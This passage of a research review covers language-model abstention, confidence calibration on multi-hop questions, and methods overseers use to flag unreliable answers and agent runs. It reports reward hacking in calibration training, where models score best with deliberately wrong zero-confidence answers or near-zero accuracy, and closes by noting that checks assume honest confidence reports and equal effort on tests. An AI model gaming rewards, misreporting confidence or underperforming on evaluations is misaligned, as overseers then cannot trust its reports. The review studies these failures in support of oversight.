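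In *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain*, Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to find the doubtful step. They had ChatGPT answer three-hop questions and decided separately for each hop whether it should abstain. In one of their methods, Compete, other models generate arguments for a different answer, and ChatGPT abstains if these usually change its answer. They report final error rates 67–81% lower than the best earlier methods, although a caption in the paper gives the reduction as 82% or more.

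A model can achieve a low error rate by answering very few questions. Across the dataset that supplied those three-hop questions, ChatGPT's answers under Compete were right 87.5% of the time. But Feng and colleagues also report the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones as a share of all questions, and it was only 3.4%. Together, these figures imply that ChatGPT answered fewer than 5% of the questions. It would have got more than half of the remaining questions right.

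### Do models notice that information is missing?

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of abstention. It tested 20 models from 2024 and 2025 on more than 35,000 questions that have no proper answer, along with others that do. Its 20 datasets include unanswerable versions of MuSiQue questions, in which the supplied paragraphs lack a necessary fact. Another model classified each response as an abstention or not, and its labels matched those of human judges 88% of the time.

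Size made almost no difference. Llama 3.1 abstained on 66% of the questions where it should have with 8 billion weights, and on 68% with 405 billion. Further training in reasoning made a large difference, for the worse:

| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstained when it should have |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| The same model after reasoning training (DeepSeek R1 Distill) | 81% | 46% |
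| Qwen2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| The same model after reasoning training (s1.1) | 80% | 43% |

The two falls average 24 points. The written reasoning often included doubts that were missing from the final answer. Letting s1.1 reason for longer raised its accuracy and either lowered its abstention rate or left it unchanged.

Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the cause is training that rewards only correct answers, but their most direct evidence for this is weak. In Tülu 3, which has a published model from each stage of training, the stage that rewards correct answers lowered the average rate of abstention by only 1 or 2 points. OpenAI's o1, which also reasons before answering, abstained about as often as GPT-4o (66% and 69%). Some ways of teaching a model to reason may therefore harm abstention much more than others.

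Reasoning models sometimes recognise partway through that a question can't be answered, and answer anyway. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, gave five open models maths problems with missing or impossible conditions. The prompt told the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked sufficient information, but they did so only 17–54% of the time. When they failed, they sometimes invented the missing information, such as a $9.99 delivery charge, and sometimes repeated the same reasoning until they ran out of tokens.

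The researchers then interrupted the reasoning at many points and asked for an answer. In more than half of the cases where a model had reasoned in circles, it could correctly abstain at one or more of these points. This is a generous measure, because each interruption gave the model another chance to say "I don't know". Liu and colleagues got better evidence by training simple classifiers on the models' hidden states. By the end of the reasoning, most of the classifiers could tell answerable problems from unanswerable ones more than 80% of the time. The hidden states therefore contained useful information that the models' answers didn't reflect. When the researchers used this information to intervene during the reasoning, abstention on unanswerable problems rose to 61–78%, and accuracy on answerable problems fell by at most 2.5 points.

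A failed join may be harder to notice than a missing condition, because nothing in the wording of a composed question reveals it.

Removing a supporting document tests composed questions more directly. In *Masking in Multi-hop QA*, Huang, Vougiouklis and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5 7B questions from MuSiQue with up to 20 documents, then removed the document needed for the first hop. The table covers questions whose first hop the model couldn't answer from memory, so without that document it should have had no way to complete the chain.

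| Accuracy before and after removal | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 26% → 21% | 29% → 29% | 30% → 29% |
| Written reasoning | 40% → 15% | 39% → 27% | 24% → 24% |
| After training on MuSiQue | 64% → 36% | 58% → 54% | 56% → 57% |

Accuracy on the longer questions hardly fell, except with written reasoning at three hops. The last hop's document, which contains the answer, was still there, so the model could often pick out a likely name or date without following the chain.

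Huang and colleagues measured accuracy, not refusals or confidence, though they conclude that models can't tell what they don't know and should have refused. If a model is right equally often with and without the document, the scoring rule doesn't favor abstaining more when the document is missing. A user who needs an answer supported by evidence would still want a warning, because the model has skipped a step. The clearest case for lower confidence is two-hop questions with written reasoning, where accuracy fell by 25 points. Repeating the experiment while also recording confidence would show whether confidence fell by a similar amount.

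### Abstention that the prompt produces

Models can also abstain too often. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, asked models to judge whether conclusions in logic problems were true or false, then added "Unknown" as a third option, even though every problem had a definite answer. In a revised version covering 2026 models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time on average, and their accuracy fell by about 20 points.

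Replacing "Unknown" with an unrelated word, such as "Cerulean", had nearly the same effect. One model's output described using "Cerulean" "as a placeholder for uncertainty". Without the extra option, the models correctly answered about 66% of the problems they had avoided. Ling and colleagues conclude that the abstentions come from a bias rather than an inability to answer.

That conclusion is too strong. Random guessing would get 50% of true-or-false problems right, so the models' 66% accuracy on the problems they had avoided suggests that they could really solve only about a third of them. The models averaged about 79% on the full set, so the problems they avoided were harder than average. Abstaining on problems with a 66% chance of success is right at a threshold of 0.75 but wrong at 0.5, and the prompt didn't specify a threshold.

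The models also chose "Unknown" more often as the number of steps in the proof increased. This is some evidence that abstention can respond to the number of steps, at least when the prompt supplies every premise. But some models abstained on more than 20% of problems with one to three steps. A test that offers an "I don't know" option on composed questions should therefore also offer it on questions about each fact alone. Otherwise, a researcher could mistake abstentions caused by the option itself for appropriate caution about combining facts.

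### Why one correction doesn't fit every question

If a model is overconfident, a developer can measure how often a sample of its answers is right at each level of stated confidence, then adjust later confidences to match. If answers given at 90% confidence are right 60% of the time, the correction changes 90% to 60%. This correction, or confidence map, can work very well on questions like those used to make it and badly on others.

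Chhikara (2026), in *Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay*, tested this on HotpotQA and MuSiQue with three open models. Each model answered every question four times, first from memory and then after one, two and three rounds of retrieval, and stated its confidence each time. Each round added more documents to the prompt. Chhikara made one correction map per model from its answers from memory, then applied it unchanged to new questions at every stage. The table gives the calibration error in percentage points, before and after correction.

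| Rounds of retrieval | Mistral Small 4 | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.2 → 2.5 | 27.7 → 2.5 | 25.5 → 2.0 |
| 1 | 27.4 → 18.1 | 12.2 → 9.5 | 22.0 → 5.5 |
| 2 | 27.3 → 16.7 | 12.7 → 8.6 | 21.0 → 7.0 |
| 3 | 15.4 → 23.0 | 6.1 → 8.0 | 12.8 → 14.6 |

The map almost eliminated the error before retrieval, reduced it less after one or two rounds, and increased it after three, when it set confidence too low. After three rounds, Mistral gave most of its answers with at least 90% confidence. These confidences averaged 93%, and 79% of the answers were right. But the map had been fitted to answers given without documents, and those were right much less often at such high confidence. It therefore cut the average to 56%, so confidence went from 14 points too high to 23 points too low.

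The paper calls these stages "depths", but they count rounds of retrieval, not hops. A question has the same number of hops throughout and usually gets easier as documents arrive. Extra hops generally make questions harder, so a map made from one-hop questions would probably err in the opposite direction, leaving confidence too high on questions with more hops.

The earlier example, in which a model states 95% on both one-hop and three-hop questions, shows why. A map made from its one-hop answers would leave 95% unchanged, and the model would still score −60. A map made from both groups would turn every 95% into 67.5%, the average accuracy, so the model would abstain on everything and score 0. No map that uses only the stated confidence can reach +80, because that confidence is the same for both groups. The map would also have to use the number of hops or some other sign of difficulty.

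Even an imperfect map can improve decisions about when to abstain. Chhikara simulated a system that answers once confidence reaches 70% and otherwise retrieves more documents, up to three rounds, before giving up. With corrected confidence, the system answered fewer MuSiQue questions, and the share of all questions that it got right fell by 3 to 17 points. But that measure treats a wrong answer and an abstention as equally bad. With the penalty that matches a 70% threshold, about 2.33 points per wrong answer, the results look different:

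| Per 100 MuSiQue questions | Right / wrong, uncorrected | Score | Right / wrong, corrected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4 | 16 / 84 | −180 | 3 / 4 | −6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 46 / 46 | −61 | 29 / 7 | +12 |
| Qwen3-235B | 42 / 54 | −84 | 39 / 27 | −23 |

All three models score much better after the correction, not counting the extra retrieval. But Mistral and Qwen would have scored higher by never answering, because fewer than 70% of their answers that passed the corrected threshold were right.

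The simulation also shows why confidence isn't enough to decide whether to keep searching. An extra round of retrieval turned a wrong answer into a right one 17.7% of the time and a right answer into a wrong one 3.6% of the time. So retrieval helped on average, but you can't tell from a model's confidence in its current answer whether the next documents will contain what it needs. Chhikara recommends estimating the benefit of another search separately.

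### Abstaining when a search fails

A system can also decide to abstain before a model writes any answer. *Predictable Failure in Multi-Hop Retrieval* (Bacellar, 2026) predicts whether a search has found every passage a question needs. The prediction is a weighted combination of up to nine simple measurements, including how closely the best passages match the question, how far the top result stands out from the rest, and how many words the question contains.

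With the better of two search systems, the top five passages were incomplete for 39.5% of MuSiQue questions. When the system answered only the half of the questions with the highest predicted chance of success, the passages were incomplete for 20.6% of them. The predicted chances were well calibrated, with an error of 0.035. These figures measure whether the passages were complete, not whether the answers were correct. A model can still fail to combine complete evidence, and it can answer correctly with incomplete evidence, as Huang and colleagues found.

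Question length was the most useful measurement on MuSiQue, probably because questions with more hops tend to be longer. Even this rough indicator of hop count could help a confidence map treat one-hop and three-hop questions differently. Length was much less useful on HoVer, a set of claims to verify, where the average match of the top three passages mattered most.

Bacellar also found that the obvious method of choosing a threshold is unreliable. The method is to find the lowest threshold that keeps the failure rate below a target on questions with known results, then use it on new questions. In 2,000 random splits of the MuSiQue questions into halves, a threshold chosen this way on one half missed its target on the other half 56–67% of the time. A threshold can meet the target on the first half partly by luck, and choosing the lowest one that meets it makes this more likely.

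A safer method approves a threshold only when there is statistical evidence that the true failure rate is below the target. It missed the target only 4–7% of the time. With a target of 30% failures, it answered 64% of the questions, compared with 80% under the simple method. With a target of 20%, the roughly 500 questions available usually provided too little evidence to approve any threshold, so the system abstained on every question. Setting separate thresholds for one, two, three and four hops would require even more data, because each group would need enough questions of its own.

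### Training a model to report honest confidence

Instead of correcting a model's confidence afterwards, developers can reward it for being honest. Damani and colleagues did this in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and learns from the reward for each. The model gives an answer and a confidence, q, and receives:

reward = c − (q − c)²

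Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The first term rewards correct answers. The second is the Brier penalty, a proper scoring rule, so the model earns the most on average by reporting p, its true chance of being right. Its average reward is then p², so it also gains by finding answers that are more likely to be right.

This reward is closely related to the rule for abstaining. Multiply the scores in that rule by 1 − t, so that a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t. This doesn't change when it pays to answer. A model that answers whenever its confidence exceeds t then has the following average score over all thresholds from 0 to 1:

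right answer: q − q²/2; wrong answer: −q²/2

Doubling these gives the reward that Damani and colleagues used. Training on it therefore prepares a model for every threshold, whereas training with a fixed penalty of 3 points would teach it only to judge whether its chance of being right is above 75%.

The choice of penalty matters because some penalties can make a deliberately wrong answer score better than an honest one. *Beyond Binary Rewards* also tries a logarithmic penalty, which is another proper scoring rule but has no upper limit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a model can avoid this penalty by giving a wrong answer with almost no confidence. If a model has a 40% chance of being right and reports that confidence honestly, it would earn an average of −0.27 under the logarithmic rule, while a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence would earn 0. In a toy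 guessing task, a model trained this way did answer "−1" with a confidence of 0. On HotpotQA, the logarithmic version behaved normally, with an accuracy of 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for the Brier version.

The Brier penalty has the same weakness if nothing rewards correct answers, since a wrong answer at 0% confidence isn't penalized. This may explain why, in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), a small Qwen model trained on HotpotQA with a Brier-score reward ended up with almost perfect calibration and an accuracy of about 0.01%.

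HotpotQA consists mainly of two-hop questions, so these methods have had some testing on composed questions. The model in *Beyond Binary Rewards* had a calibration error of only 0.03 on HotpotQA, but 0.21 on average across six other datasets. Its AUROC on HotpotQA was 0.69, so its confidence was only moderately good at identifying which questions to skip.

Rewarding agreement between repeated answers may work better. The method in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* has a model answer each question eight times during training. It rewards right answers for agreeing with the others and wrong answers for disagreeing. This discourages the model from repeating the same wrong answer, which would make agreement misleadingly high. On HotpotQA, the AUROC of agreement for three models rose from 0.71–0.84 before training to 0.87–0.93 after. Versions trained with Damani and colleagues' reward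 scored 0.67–0.75, but those scores used the models' stated confidence instead of agreement.

*RL-ARC* (2026) extends the Brier reward to use confidence the model states during its reasoning as well as at the end. On a composed question, this might keep the model's doubt about the director from disappearing once it has written a name.

Good calibration on HotpotQA doesn't show that confidence falls correctly with each extra hop, because a model could learn the typical success rate for two-hop questions and report something close to it every time. The best evidence that training on two-hop questions can carry over to three and four hops comes from Fan and colleagues' multi-agent system, but its models searched for documents instead of answering from memory. To test abstention directly, researchers could train a model on one-hop and two-hop questions, then give it longer questions built from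 facts it knows and score it at several thresholds, with and without written reasoning.

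## How can an overseer use confidence on composed questions?

An overseer is a person or system that must decide which of a model's answers to trust, check or reject. An overseer can find answers that rest on a fact the model is unsure of by asking it about each part of a composed question. These checks don't show whether the model failed to combine facts it knows. To catch those failures, the overseer needs to know how accurate the model is at each number of hops, or needs a second answer worked out one step at a time.

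### Comparing an answer with its parts

The basic check has five steps:

1. Split the question into its parts.
2. Ask the model each part in a separate conversation, putting its own answer to the first part into the second.
3. Multiply its confidences in the parts.
4. Subtract the product from its confidence in the whole question.
5. Review the answers with the largest excesses first.

Suppose a model states 95% confidence in its answers to two composed questions:

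| | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the whole | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Confidence in the first part | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Confidence in the second part | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Product of the parts | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| Excess | 0.43 | −0.03 |

The overseer would flag the first answer, because a model that is only 55% sure of the second fact rarely has good reason to be 95% sure of the whole answer. It can have good reason, for example if it has memorised the answer, so the overseer should look the answer up before rejecting it.

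The second answer passes the check. But if the model answered immediately and combines such facts only half the time, the answer has about a 49% chance of being right. The check can't detect this because the product reflects only the model's uncertainty about each fact.

Unlike Matta and colleagues, an overseer usually doesn't have the correct answer to the first part and must use the model's answer instead. This avoids false alarms when the model is sure of a wrong first answer, but it also lets the resulting wrong final answer pass.

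The check is nearly useless when the model's confidence is almost always near its maximum. Agreement among sampled answers varies more, but it is noisy, so some of the largest excesses will be due to chance. An overseer can sample new answers to the flagged questions and keep the questions where the excess is still large.

The check also fails if the model is overconfident about the parts. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, gave Qwen2.5 32B chains of four unrelated questions and counted a chain as a success only if all four answers were right. The model got 73–79% of the single questions right but stated 90–98% confidence. Multiplying its confidences predicted success on 65–91% of chains, but the model actually succeeded on 29–42%.

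The multiplication worked well. In one test with maths questions, the product of the model's actual accuracies on the single questions was 39%, and the model got 38% of the chains right. No chain required joining facts, so the overconfidence came from the single questions.

If a model is overconfident about single facts, the product of its stated confidences in the parts of a composed question will be too high. An overseer can reduce this error by first replacing each part's stated confidence with the model's accuracy on single-fact questions answered at that confidence. This correction suits the parts but works poorly when applied directly to the composed answer. For example, if only 75% of the single-fact answers given at 95% confidence are right, the product for two such parts falls from 90% to 56%. A composed answer stated at 95% then exceeds the product by 39 points rather than 5. The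 correction is still the same for every fact stated at 95%, even if the model knows some of them better than others.

### Catching failed joins

An overseer can allow for failed joins by measuring how often they happen. The overseer gives the model composed questions with known answers, keeps those whose parts the model knows, and records how often the model answers the whole question correctly at each number of hops. If the model succeeds half the time on two-hop questions, the expected confidence for the second question above becomes 0.98 × 0.5, or 0.49. The excess is then 0.46, so the overseer flags the answer.

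The test questions must resemble the real ones, because a model's success at combining facts depends heavily on the kind of bridge entity (the entity that links the facts), on whether the model reasons in writing, and on whether the prompt contains the facts. Even when the test questions match well, the model's accuracy on them provides only one estimate for a whole group of questions, so an overseer can't use it to identify the individual answers where the model failed to combine the facts.

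An overseer can expose a mistake by asking the model the whole question directly, then asking the parts in order and checking whether the two final answers agree. For example, a model might immediately name Eleanor Roosevelt when asked who was First Lady when the Second World War ended. But when asked who was president at that point, it says Harry Truman, and when asked who Truman's wife was, it says Bess Truman.

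Bottman, Liu and Richardson (2026), in *Operadic consistency*, compared direct answers with rebuilt ones on 12 models and four datasets, using question splits from the datasets or from human annotators. Their baseline was the agreement among three step-by-step answers. Adding the comparison to it raised the AUROC by 0.09 to 0.16.

That probably overstates the benefit. Bottman and colleagues describe the comparison as equal in compute, but the combined measure needs both sets of three calls. The baseline also ignores the direct answer, which is the answer they scored. If a model fails to join two facts when answering directly but succeeds every time it works step by step, the baseline gives full confidence to a wrong answer. Comparing the direct answer with one step-by-step answer might provide much of the gain.

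An overseer can also use the comparison to judge a whole model. Bottman and colleagues predicted each model's accuracy from the share of questions on which its two answers agreed. They fitted the relationship on the other eleven models, so they needed no answer key for the model whose accuracy they were predicting. The predictions were off by 3 percentage points on average.

They also tested five models that write out their reasoning, and took the sub-questions from that reasoning. The AUROC rose by between 0.05 and 0.13, although they had to discard responses that contained no clear sub-question.

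The two checks catch different problems:

| Problem | Product of the parts | Rebuilt answer |
|---|---|---|
| The model is unsure of a fact | Flags the answer | Flags it only if the model recalls the fact differently the second time |
| The model fails to join facts it knows | Passes it | Usually flags it |
| The model is sure of a wrong fact | Passes it | Usually passes it |

An overseer needs an outside source to catch the last problem. In the second case, the overseer should normally replace the direct answer with the rebuilt one, rather than treat the rebuilt one only as a warning. If the model gets each fact right 99% of the time, the rebuilt answer is right about 98% of the time.

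### Carrying doubt from step to step

A rebuilt answer follows only one answer to each part, while a fuller method keeps the alternatives, so that doubt about one part carries through to the final answer. Suppose a model is asked what year the director of *Jaws* was born. It names Spielberg as the director in eight of ten runs and Lucas in two. It gives 1946 in nine of ten runs when told that the director was Spielberg, and 1944 in every run when told that it was Lucas. Its combined confidence is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, for 1946 and 0.2 × 1, or 20%, for 1944.

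In *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Liu, Fu and Wu applied this method to Llama 3.1 70B on 2,417 MuSiQue questions. They supplied the relevant paragraphs, along with the dataset's own sub-questions and the links showing which depend on which. These are the main results:

| Source of confidence | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 48.7% | 0.686 | 0.271 |
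| Sampling agreement with written reasoning | 57.2% | 0.766 | 0.161 |
| Doubt carried through the steps | 56.8% | 0.795 | 0.206 |
| The same, with smoothing | 56.8% | 0.790 | 0.147 |

Carrying doubt forward made confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but worse calibrated. This is partly because the method treats a step as certain when all ten runs agree, and ten is a small sample. Smoothing adds a small count to every answer the model has given to that step, so that no answer starts at zero. This removed the calibration problem, and confidence separated right answers from wrong ones almost as well as before. It also cut the share of wrong answers given with at least 90% confidence from 11% to 7%.

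Liu, Fu and Wu also measured ordinary sampling agreement with the same sub-questions and links in the prompt. The AUROC was 0.764, no better than without them, so the gain came from the calculation.

The method also helps an overseer find where an answer went wrong. Among wrong answers, the step with the lowest confidence was the first wrong one 70% of the time. Picking a step at random would find the first error roughly 40% of the time on this mix of two-, three- and four-hop questions. An overseer who can check only one step should therefore check the one with the lowest confidence.

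The benefit depended on the number of hops:

| AUROC | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling agreement | 0.753 | 0.770 | 0.780 |
| Doubt carried through the steps | 0.795 | 0.816 | 0.752 |

The drop at four hops may be chance, but accuracy on those questions clearly fell, from 50% to 39%. Wrong answers to early steps probably caused errors in later ones. There was also no gain with another model, Qwen3 32B, whose AUROC fell from 0.776 to 0.756.

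Real questions don't come with correct sub-questions and links. When Llama drew the links itself, they matched the dataset's exactly on 78% of questions. On 446 questions where its links were usable but different, the AUROC was 0.738 with Llama's links and 0.755 with the dataset's.

Splitting the question from scratch is harder. Llama recovered 92% of the steps in two-hop questions but only 59% in four-hop ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered 97% and 92%. The true figures may be higher, because Liu, Fu and Wu matched steps by similar wording and could have missed valid alternatives. Still, if a check multiplies confidences, a missing step makes the product too high because the doubt about that step is left out. The overseer may then miss a bad answer.

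### Checking the evidence behind a right answer

A model can reach the right answer using a wrong fact. For example, it might say Akira Kurosawa won an Academy Award before Quentin Tarantino when asked who won first, because it believes Kurosawa won in 1980 and Tarantino in 1994. Kurosawa is the right answer, but his first award came in the early 1950s. The wrong date matters if the overseer plans to reuse it.

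The example comes from Ishii, Inoue and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-grained Confidence Estimation for Spurious Correctness Detection in Large Language Models*. They had models list the facts behind each answer, and sampled ten responses to each of 1,000 Japanese questions. A fact's confidence was the share of the ten responses that included it. They then used the least certain fact to predict which right answers rested on wrong evidence. The table compares its AUROC with those of two broader measures:

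| Model | Least certain fact | Confidence in the answer | Confidence in the reasoning as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

The scores for the reasoning as a whole use stated confidence and the others use sampling, so part of that difference may come from the method. It is fairer to compare confidence in the least certain fact with confidence in the answer, and this comparison shows that confidence in an answer is a weak guide to whether its evidence is right. The results were similar on 300 English questions.

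Ishii and colleagues also examined 90 wrong facts that appeared in all ten responses. About half were numbers close to the right one, such as 1873 instead of 1871, and 38% named a similar person, company or place instead of the right one. An overseer should therefore verify important dates and names even when they are the same in every response.

### Confidence across an agent's run

An agent is a model that works through a task in several steps, often searching or using other tools. Since it may state its confidence after each step, an overseer could stop a run before it finishes. In one experiment by Lin and colleagues, an agent answering HotpotQA questions estimated its chance of success as it went:

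| Step | Runs that reached it | Average stated chance of success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 49% | 66% |
| 3 | 256 | 84% | 68% |
| 4 | 55 | 62% | 35% |
| 6 | 15 | 45% | 13% |

The agent was underconfident at first and overconfident later, so an average over all steps would hide much of the error. From the third step to the sixth, its confidence fell 39 points, but its success rate fell 55. Long runs probably involve harder questions, so an overseer could treat an unusually long run as a warning in itself.

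Applying the same correction to every step cut overconfidence at the third step from 16 points to 1, but increased it at the sixth from 32 to 41. The sixth-step figures are rough because only 15 runs got that far.

Another approach combines the doubts of an agent's separate components. Donaldson, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Uncertainty Propagation for Agentic RAG Pipelines*, used a planner, an evaluator of the evidence and a generator that writes the answer. Their rule treats a run as sound only if all three components are. They tested it on 200 questions from each of two datasets:

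| Dataset and model | AUROC, generator alone | AUROC, combined | Calibration error, generator alone | Calibration error, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.699 | 0.716 | 0.250 | 0.138 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4.1 nano | 0.715 | 0.724 | 0.274 | 0.112 |
| StrategyQA, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.588 | 0.559 | 0.370 | 0.481 |
| StrategyQA, GPT-4.1 nano | 0.621 | 0.608 | 0.423 | 0.494 |

The differences in AUROC are small enough that they could be due to chance. The changes in calibration are larger and probably occur because the rule can only lower confidence. That helps on HotpotQA, where these models were usually wrong, and hurts on StrategyQA, where they were right more often. The planner's and evaluator's signals were also no better than random on StrategyQA, so including them added noise.

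*Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) describes two more flexible methods. SAUP weights each step's uncertainty according to the situation, and UProp separates uncertainty about the current decision from uncertainty inherited from earlier ones. Donaldson and colleagues cite UProp scores of 0.747 and 0.719 on HotpotQA, which are close to their own.

An overseer with records of past runs can instead use them to learn which runs are likely to fail. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) summarised the token probabilities from each run in 48 measurements, such as how sure the agent was at its first and last steps and how much its certainty varied, and trained a simple statistical model to predict success from them. On the single-fact questions in SimpleQA, this model's predictions had a calibration error of 0.068, compared with 0.121 for stated confidence, and an AUROC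 of 0.752, compared with 0.655.

The version trained on SimpleQA worked just as well on HotpotQA (calibration error 0.070) as one trained on HotpotQA itself (0.082), so composed questions don't always need their own correction. But these agents could search and work in several steps. The result may not hold when a model answers immediately, where combining the facts is the main difficulty.

The correction transferred badly to less similar tasks. On GPQA's graduate-level science questions, the version trained on SimpleQA had a calibration error of 0.304, compared with 0.102 for one trained on GPQA. Zhang and colleagues got better results by training on seven datasets together. On GAIA, a set of tasks that require planning and tools, the version trained on all seven had a calibration error of 0.118, compared with 0.142 for one trained on GAIA. It was slightly worse at ranking, with an AUROC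 of 0.647 compared with 0.686.

### What the checks cost

The table shows roughly how many answers each method needs for a two-hop question, counting the original answer but not the work of splitting the question.

| Method | Answers needed |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence alone | 1 |
| Comparing the whole with its parts, using stated confidence | 3 |
| The same, with 16 samples per question | 48 |
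| Rebuilding the answer | 3 |
| Sampling agreement, or confidence in each fact | 10 |
| Carrying doubt through the steps | 26 |

Carrying doubt forward from hop to hop requires the model to generate about 80 answers for a four-hop question, because each new alternative needs its own set of samples. Recalibrating whole runs needs no extra answers but requires access to token probabilities and to past runs labeled as successes or failures.

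An overseer can save money by running the cheaper check on every answer and the fuller check only on the most suspicious ones. Rebuilding 1,000 two-hop answers one hop at a time takes 2,000 extra calls. Carrying uncertainty from the first hop into the second takes about 2,600 more answers for the 100 most suspicious cases, compared with about 26,000 for all 1,000.

### Reading the written steps

Models have difficulty joining facts without writing out their reasoning, and this helps oversight. Greenblatt and Balesni and colleagues both found that written reasoning helped greatly, so a plan that depends on several joined facts will tend to need written steps. Suppose an agent must find which company makes a part, where that company's nearest warehouse is, and which carrier delivers from there. If it can't join those facts without writing, it has to write down the company and the warehouse,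 and an overseer can check each one before the agent places an order.

Written steps are most informative when the model needs them. If it gets 20% of composed questions right immediately and 95% with written reasoning, it probably relies heavily on that reasoning. If it gets 95% right either way, the reasoning may be an explanation added to an answer it could already produce. Bottman and colleagues cite earlier research in which a biased prompt changed a model's answer and the model then justified the new answer in its written reasoning. An overseer should therefore measure accuracy with and without written reasoning, on questions like the ones the model will face.

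This advantage is shrinking. GPT-6 Astra can join about four or five facts without writing out the steps, roughly twice as many as the model it was compared with. Models can also join more facts when the prompt contains them, as it often does when an agent has just searched. An overseer who relied on written steps with one model would need to measure how many facts the next model can join without them.

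All the checks that use a model's confidence also assume that the model reports it honestly. The studies described here tested models with no apparent reason to misreport it. Accuracy on questions with known answers is safer to rely on because it doesn't depend on reported confidence, but it still assumes that the model tries as hard on the test as it does in use.
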